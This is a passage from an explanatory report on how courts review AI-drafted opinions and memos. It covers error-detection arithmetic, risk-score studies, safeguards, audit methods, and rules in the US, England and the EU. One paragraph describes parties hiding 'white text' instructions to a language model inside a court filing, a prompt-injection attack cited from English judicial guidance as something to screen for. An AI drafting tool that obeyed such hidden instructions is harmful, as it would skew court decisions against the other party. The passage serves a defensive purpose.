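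But the experiment does not test whether students would have caught a bad summary. Two lawyers rated AI summaries of 100 complaints, and the researchers used only complaints whose summaries both lawyers considered good enough to publish. Both lawyers approved 58 summaries, and at least one approved 91. A student who trusted the summary completely would therefore have done as well in this study as one who checked it against the complaint. A court that adopted the tool would also have to deal with summaries like the 42 that were excluded.

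The questions were also about what the complaint contained and whether the plaintiff should win. Students did not have to find cases that the complaint had failed to cite. The AI was a specialised system that predates today's chatbots, so the exact time savings are weak evidence of how much time current products would save.

### Why a drafted argument differs from a risk score

Judges have used risk scores in criminal courts longer than any other kind of computer advice. These scores estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Judges use them when deciding on pretrial release, sentences and parole.

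Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and found that the scores have had modest effects, at most, on judges' decisions. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges followed the recommendations of one widely used tool 70% of the time, but those judges mispredicted reoffending about as often as judges who did not see the recommendations. Other studies found that judges often overruled the scores. In Virginia, the scores' influence on sentences declined over time, whereas it would be expected to grow if judges had gradually stopped thinking for themselves.

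Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. This is a fair reading, but the 70% figure alone cannot settle the question, because judges would have made many of the same decisions without the tool. Frequent overruling does not prove good review either. In one study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm's recommendations and others did worse. Those who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, although such addresses did not predict misconduct particularly well. The research covers only a few tools, nearly all in the United States.

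Judges may be less independent of AI drafts than of risk scores. A risk score is a single number that the judge sees beside the charges, the defendant's record and the lawyers' arguments, and she can form her own view from those. An AI draft gives her only a selection of the facts and arguments. If she relies on it instead of the file, she may never see the material that would have made her disagree.

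Rejecting a 20-page draft also takes more work than rejecting a risk score. The judge has to rewrite the draft, ask for another or explain to a colleague what is wrong with it, whereas she can reject a score just by making a different decision. At the end of a long day, she may decide that a doubtful paragraph is good enough. The draft also contains the reasons she would need to defend her decision, while a score contains almost none.

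A draft is easier to check than a score in one respect, because the judge can open the sources it cites, whereas she may not be able to see the formula behind the score.

Researchers also find risk scores easier to study. If a released defendant misses a hearing, the prediction that he would attend was wrong. No comparable event shows whether a legal opinion was correct, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give this as a reason for concentrating on risk scores. Their review deliberately leaves out systems that write documents.

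### How many faulty drafts get signed

None of the experiments described here planted errors in AI-drafted opinions and gave them to sitting judges, so there is no measured rate at which judges catch errors in such drafts. If the true rate were 60%, measuring it to within ten percentage points either way would take about 92 independent chances to catch an error, compared with 19 in the address results above.

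Invented numbers can still show how the quality of drafts and the quality of review combine. If the reviewer properly repairs every faulty draft she catches, then

faulty drafts signed = faulty drafts written × (1 − detection rate)

| Faulty drafts per 100 | Detection rate | Faulty drafts signed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 4 |
| 5 | 60% | 2 |
| 5 | 20% | 4 |
| 5 | 10% | 4.5 |

The first row could describe a court where clerks write the drafts. If an AI system halves the number of faulty drafts from 10 to 5 and the reviewer stays as alert as before, the court signs half as many faulty drafts. If her detection rate drops to 20%, the court signs as many as it did with the clerks, and below 20% it signs more. Her detection rate could fall much less if the AI system reduced the number of faulty drafts only from 10 to 8, because she would have to catch at least half of the eight to keep the court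 from signing more than four.

The formula is optimistic because it counts every fault caught as a fault fixed, yet Judge Wingate's corrected order still cited an invented case. It also leaves out sound drafts that the reviewer wrongly rejects, the type of error that the Los Angeles assistant helped most with for addresses.

A reviewer's detection rate can fall even when she is as careful as before, so a court that tracks only that rate could wrongly conclude that her review has become worse. Suppose ten drafts in 100 are faulty, six because of bad citations and four because they omit something important. The reviewer catches five of the bad citations and one of the omissions. Her detection rate is 60%, and four faulty drafts go out. The court then installs software that removes all the bad citations before she sees the drafts. She still catches one omission in four, so her detection rate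 is now 25%, but only three faulty drafts go out.

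## Procedures that make review more reliable

A court can sign fewer faulty drafts by getting better drafts or by catching more of their faults. Judges, researchers and legislators have proposed safeguards of both kinds, and some chambers already use them. Most safeguards protect only some of the six parts of quality, so a court usually needs more than one.

| Safeguard | What it mainly protects | Main cost |
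|---|---|---|
| Deciding before reading the draft | The result | The judge has to study the file first |
| Finding quotations before writing the text | Support for claims; accuracy about the record | The vendor has to build the tool this way |
| Checklist | Whatever is on the list | Lawyers' time to write it, then minutes per item |
| Second independent reader | Potentially all six parts | A second reading of the draft and the file |
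| Printed copies of cited cases | The existence of authorities | A few minutes per case |
| A memo for each side | Missing arguments; the reasoning | Twice as much to read |
| Citation-checking software | The existence of authorities; exact quotations | A licence, and time to verify its results |
| Ban on staff use | Faults that only AI makes | The time AI would have saved |
| Training | Potentially all six parts | Working hours |
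| Disclosure to the parties | Whatever the parties can check | Suspicion and disputes about AI |

### Settling the answer and the evidence first

Many judges already decide how to rule before a draft exists. In ABA Journal's *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?*, the former federal judge Shira Scheindlin explains that most judges discuss each issue with the law clerk, so that the clerk knows how the judge wants to rule. The clerk then writes a first draft, which the judge reviews carefully and often edits heavily. The discussion lets the clerk object before writing anything, a step the judge skips by typing the outcome into an AI system instead.

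Such a judge could still write down the result, her main reasons and her doubts before she opens the draft, then compare the draft with her notes instead of relying on memory. The Greek teachers who saw a wrong provisional score gave scores too close to it. This is a reason to form a view first, although the experiment did not test whether doing so helps.

Deciding first fails when the judge decides on too little information, because the draft will then support a poor decision. It also does nothing about invented cases or misquoted testimony. It works best when the judge knows the subject well. Colin Birss, the English appeals judge, used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes him saying he was about to do the task himself and could recognise an acceptable answer.

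The software can also choose its quotations before it writes, as the Los Angeles debt-case assistant does. Worledge and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in favour of this design. In one, Slobodkin and colleagues found fewer unsupported claims when a system chose its evidence beforehand than when it produced the answer and citations together. In the other, three members of the debt-case team found that writing from preselected quotations produced more accurate and complete citations than existing products did.

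These results show that the design improves drafts, but not that reviewers catch more of the remaining faults. A court buying a tool should ask which design it uses. Klapper's statement that Learned Hand compares every sentence with its citations doesn't show which design Learned Hand uses, because a system can make that comparison after writing the text.

An exact quotation can still mislead. In the invented warehouse example, the manager did deny knowing about the leak, but the guard contradicted him 17 pages later. A party can also hide instructions to a language model in a filing. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which applies in England and Wales, warns about this use of "white text", such as white letters on a white page. A judge who opens the filing can't see the text, so the court's software has to check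 for it before the drafting tool reads the file.

### Checklists and second readers

A good checklist takes a lot of work to write. Lawyers, judges and research attorneys revised the one for the Los Angeles debt cases several times and split each requirement into smaller questions. A case met a requirement only if it passed all of that requirement's questions. Only 11 of the roughly 8,400 answers that law students gave in the audit were "unclear", so the questions were specific enough to answer. But students with and without the AI assistant assessed the same requirements, so the experiment does not show how much the list itself helped.

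A checklist can also create false confidence. Reviewers at the Board of Veterans' Appeals used checklists but passed most defective explanations because error was defined narrowly. For bench memos, a court could at least list questions that arise in nearly every case, such as whether there is still a live dispute and whether the memo answers each of the losing side's arguments. The first question would have brought up the mootness problem in Schlegel's case. Reviewers should have to write down the page or authority that supports each answer, because otherwise they could tick a box without checking.

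Since his faulty order of July 2025, Wingate has required a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him. His chambers also prints every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attaches the copies to the final draft. The invented *Cousins* decision could not have been printed, so this rule would have exposed it if the rule also covered earlier orders that a new order incorporates by reference, which is how *Cousins* became part of the injunction. The copies also help the judge check that a case supports the claim it is cited for, although they don't prove that anyone has read it. They would not have revealed that the order named the wrong parties.

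Suppose each of two readers catches 60% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%

If the second reader misses exactly what the first one missed, the two together still catch only 60% of the errors. The second reader should therefore work without the first reader's notes and, if possible, start from the briefs instead of the draft.

Requiring a second signature does not ensure that a second person reads the work carefully. In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) described a filing that two lawyers had signed even though it contained at least eight invented citations. One of them had not read the cases and "simply signed his name". The judge's staff caught the invented citations. This suggests that chambers lawyers can catch such errors, but they were reading an outside lawyer's work, and people may be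 less suspicious of a colleague's draft.

Adding reviewers does not help if a draft never reaches them. Judges Wingate and Neals both say that their faulty drafts bypassed several levels of review, including citation-checking tools. The obvious remedy would be for the office that files orders to refuse any order that arrives without a signed record of the final check. This would take little effort.

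### A memo for each side

A judge can ask an AI system to write the strongest memo for each side, using the same file but separate sessions. She can then check the points where the memos differ. If one cites a precedent that the other leaves out, she can read the precedent and decide whether it matters. This can reveal an omission that she would miss in a single neutral memo, and it reduces the risk that the system supports the answer implied by the question.

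A version that takes less effort is to ask for objections to a decision the judge has already reached. Sarah Smith, a trial judge in Illinois, does something similar with the research tool Westlaw CoCounsel, testing rulings against case law to find their weaknesses, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift*.

*Sanders* shows that an opinion for the opposite result can change experienced judges' minds, but not that two memos usually lead to better decisions. Two fluent memos can make an easy case look close, and they give the judge twice as many citations to check. They may also share a mistake, because the same model wrote them from the same filings. For example, if neither party mentioned that the case was moot, both memos may omit it too. Given the extra reading, this safeguard makes more sense for a difficult question of law than for a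 routine motion.

### Why citation checks come last

Citation-checking software can confirm within minutes that the cases exist and the quotations match, but the result applies only to the text it checked. The Connecticut Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Tov Realty LLC v. Suarez* shows what can happen after such a check, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *ChatGPT Editing Adding Hallucinations to Otherwise Accurate Material?* reproduces the court's account.

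A lawyer researched his filings in LexisNexis, a legal database, and used its citation service to verify the cases and quotations in his rough drafts. He then pasted the drafts into ChatGPT to improve the writing and didn't notice that it had altered some citations and added new ones. Colleagues at his firm reviewed the documents, but nobody rechecked the citations because the legal points were still correct. Lawyers for outside groups that had submitted views in the case told the court about the apparent hallucinations.

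The court ordered the lawyer to take six extra hours of legal education, including three on generative AI, and ordered him and his firm to donate $1,000 each towards educating other lawyers. The lawyer and his firm gave the account of how the errors arose, but the court accepted it, and the post's author had heard of similar cases.

The reviewers' knowledge of the law seems to have kept them from checking the sources, because they could already see that each proposition was right. The same could happen to a judge who uses AI only in areas she knows well. Her expertise helps her recognise bad reasoning, but an invented citation attached to a correct rule may look normal to her.

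The post describes two remedies. The writer can repeat the citation check and proofreading after the AI edit, or ask the AI system only for suggestions and make the changes by hand. A third remedy is to compare the checked version with the edited one in a word processor, which marks every change, including a new page number in a citation.

Reviewers should look for missing precedents and weak arguments early, when there is still time to rewrite. After the last edit, they should check that the cases exist and the quotations match their sources. They have to repeat this check if the text changes again. This final check is consistent with the Federal Judicial Center's advice to have a fresh reader check the citations in the last draft.

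The checking software may also make mistakes. Neals and Wingate both write that their citation-checking tools include AI and that their clerks verify the tools' work. A court therefore needs to know how often its software passes bad citations and how often it flags good ones.

### Bans, training and disclosure

The intern who used ChatGPT for Neals's faulty opinion broke a ban that Neals had announced only verbally. Neals has since put the ban in writing for all clerks and interns. A written ban may prevent misunderstandings, but it won't stop someone willing to ignore it. This one violation does not show that bans never work, since nobody outside chambers hears about the interns who obey them.

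Bans have two other weaknesses. Neals distinguishes generative AI from ordinary research tools, but many of those tools now include AI features that users cannot avoid. And an intern who breaks a ban has a reason to hide it, so the reviewer doesn't know to look for invented quotations. Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports that a third of the federal judges surveyed let their staff use AI. Those judges can require staff to mark the passages that AI drafted. The English guidance similarly advises judges to discuss AI use with their staff.

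Few courts seem to require AI training. A consultant at the National Center for State Courts knew of no state court system that had made it mandatory for judges, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). Some law schools have begun training future clerks while they are still students. In 2025, Case Western Reserve's law school began requiring first-year students to be certified in legal AI, and at least eight schools followed within a year, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

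In Pakistan, training changed how judges used JudgeGPT, but the trial did not measure whether they caught more of its mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that suppliers of AI systems will only warn users about automation bias. Tiredness, workload and screen design also contribute to this bias, and a warning does not change them. Training can also make reviewers reject sound output. It would be better to have reviewers check drafts containing known faults, then show them what they missed and which of their objections were mistaken.

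Disclosure instead relies on the parties to find the faults. In August 2026, Judge Smith issued a general statement that she uses AI for tasks such as editing and summarising and never delegates decisions to it. She already required lawyers to tell opposing counsel about some of their AI use and thought it unfair to hold herself to a lower standard. She also hoped to reduce suspicion about AI in courts.

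A general statement about using AI helps the public understand a judge's practice, but it does not identify which orders the losing side should examine, as a note on each order would. Such notes may lead parties to attack the use of AI instead of any actual error, and Rodriguez's openness about his own experiments led to a critical footnote from an appeals court. Disclosure also does not help the parties check bench memos, which they never see.

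Disclosing that AI helped write a document can help reviewers detect errors, because a reader who knows this has more reason to look up the quotations. R Street argues, correctly, that lawyers' duty to be accurate is the same whether or not they used AI. It concludes that special rules on disclosure and review add little except confusion, and points out that one federal district in Texas requires a statement on the first page of an AI-assisted filing, while New York's court system discourages such requirements.

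The losing side can look for errors without waiting for disclosure. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* recommends that litigants check every adverse decision for hallucinations, which costs less than an appeal. Its author suspects that judges who delegate much of their work to clerks will not do these checks themselves. The advice is sensible but of little use to someone with no lawyer and no access to a legal database.

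### How a court can measure its own review

A court can estimate how many faults its readers miss without knowing the total in advance. Suppose two people independently read the same set of drafts. The first finds 12 faults and the second finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second reader therefore found half of the faults that the first had found. If that reader also found half of all the faults, the 10 must be half of the total, so there are 20. In general,

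total faults ≈ (first reader's faults × second reader's faults) / faults in common

which here gives 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the readers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so they missed about 4. The estimated detection rates are 12 out of 20, or 60%, for the first reader and 50% for the second.

The method assumes that the readers work independently and that every fault is about equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. If the drafts also omit ten precedents that neither reader knows about, the real total is 30 faults, but the formula still gives 20. Readers with the same training miss many of the same faults, so the estimate is usually too low.

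Mistaken objections make the estimate too high. If two of the second reader's ten faults turn out to be sound passages, the estimated total falls from 20 to 12 × 8 / 6 = 16, and the estimated number of missed faults falls from four to two. Someone must therefore confirm the faults before doing the calculation. Because the counts are small, the estimate is also sensitive to how many faults the readers have in common. With the original ten faults, it would be 24 if they shared five instead of six, and about 17 if they shared seven.

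A stronger check is to redo some of the work. The court picks reviewed drafts at random, and lawyers who have not seen them analyse those cases again from the briefs and the record. Suppose they redo 75 and find no serious fault in the drafts. The true rate of serious faults could still be above zero, because the sample may have been lucky. If the rate is p, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)⁷⁵. Setting this equal to 5% gives

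p = 1 − 0.05^(1/75) ≈ 3.9%

If none of 75 drafts has a serious fault, the court can say with 95% confidence that the rate of serious faults is below about 4%. When no faults are found, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of drafts, so lowering it to 1% would take about 300 drafts without a serious fault. One serious fault among the 75 would raise the limit to about 6%.

Even the clean result may not be very reassuring, because a rate of 4% would mean 200 seriously faulty orders a year in a court that issues 5,000. The audit would also take 450 hours, or about 11 weeks of one lawyer's time, assuming six hours for each of the 75 cases. A court could audit routine motions and difficult questions of law separately, because a low error rate on routine motions is weak evidence of a low rate on difficult questions.

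Reading each case three times can be practical when the cases are repetitive. In the audit of Los Angeles debt judgments, law students' three readings of each case took about 133 hours in total. Worledge and colleagues did not use the court's own decisions as the answer key because the court had made them under severe time pressure.

Their figures also show why courts should be careful with simple agreement rates. On whether the plaintiff had stated and proved the balance of the debt, pairs of students agreed 92% of the time. But nearly all the cases passed this test, so two students would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

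kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa was .50, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 84% agreement. On two other requirements, the students agreed every time because they found no defects, so their agreement does not show that any of them could have recognised one.

An audit of signed drafts counts the faults reviewers missed but not the ones they caught. To estimate the detection rate, the court must also keep the drafts as reviewers received them and check a sample of these originals. If faults are rare, a sample of 75 may contain only a handful. The court can get more by planting known faults in drafts for closed cases, where a missed error harms nobody. Some of the test drafts should be sound, so that the test also measures how often reviewers object without reason.

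The auditors should not report to the people who chose the drafting tool. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, only a study with outside researchers exposed the weak review.

### What the rules require

The rules on AI drafting mostly require someone to review the output, but they include much less about how a court would know that the review works.

| Rule | What it requires | Must anyone show that review works? |
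|---|---|---|
| US federal interim guidance (July 2025) | Recommends independent verification of all AI output | Not according to the official summary |
| California court rule 10.430 (2025) | Courts that allow AI must adopt a policy that includes checking its output | No |
| California's SB 574 (passed 2026) | A responsible lawyer must personally read and verify every citation in a court filing | No |
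| English judicial guidance (October 2025) | Judges must check accuracy and read the underlying documents | No |
| English position statement (October 2026) | The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output | A central group oversees pilots of the tools |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively | Arguably yes |

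The US guidance is known mainly from a letter to Senator Grassley from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), the agency that supports the federal courts. According to the letter, the guidance warns against delegating decisions to AI and recommends "extreme caution" with novel legal questions. It also states that users are accountable for the work and suggests that they consider disclosing AI use. These are recommendations, and each federal district sets its own policy.

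Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the federal courts' AI task force, said in September 2026 that the task force had made 30 recommendations and might issue further guidance within a year, according to a Reuters story cited in InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026).

California's court rule requires any court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy under which users must take reasonable steps to verify the output. The phrase "reasonable steps" leaves each court to decide how long to spend checking a draft. A companion standard covers judges' work on their own cases.

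In January 2026, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) described a bill on the use of generative AI by lawyers and arbitrators. By July, the bill's title also covered judicial officers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026), which noted that judges as well as lawyers had relied carelessly on AI output. Internet for Lawyers' *California Passes Law Governing Attorney Use of Generative AI* reports that the legislature approved the bill on 1 September and that it went to Governor Gavin Newsom. GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *SB 574*, still described it as a proposed law on 2 October.

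Under the final wording given in Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*, a court filing may not contain a citation that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading" has not personally read and verified. Because this requirement applies to the document as filed, it would cover a citation that ChatGPT added after the lawyer's check, as in *Tov Realty*. It would not require a judge to read every case cited in an order, because it concerns lawyers' filings.

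The guidance in England and Wales is stricter about which tasks AI should be used for. It does not recommend AI for legal research that the user cannot verify independently, or public chatbots for legal analysis. By contrast, the National Center for State Courts, in a framework that R Street reproduces, rates legal research and drafting opinions as "moderate" risk, below pretrial risk scores. The framework reasonably ranks tasks by their potential to violate people's rights, but a judge can reject a risk score much more easily than a 20-page draft.

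English judges do not generally have to disclose how they prepared a judgment, so the parties may never learn that AI helped. Under the newer position statement, only a central steering group can approve pilots and tools, and staff can raise concerns with it. Before a tool spreads to other courts, the group could require tests of whether reviewers catch errors deliberately planted in drafts, because a rule that judges must approve every output does not by itself show whether they catch errors.

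Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring proof that human oversight is effective. It applies to high-risk systems, including those that help courts research and apply the law. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning about automation bias in the system's manual should not be enough, because the article requires oversight to be effective. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. On this reading, a court that gave its reviewers four minutes per file might have trouble showing that it had complied.

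The duty is not yet in force for these systems. National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules, and those for AI in courts now apply from 2 December 2027. Enforcement will be hard even then, because regulators will rarely know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier expect regulators to rely on experts who examine the conditions of review. The system's records could help. If the time stamps show that a reviewer approved a long draft after two minutes, a regulator would have reason to doubt that the review was effective, even without knowing the right answer.
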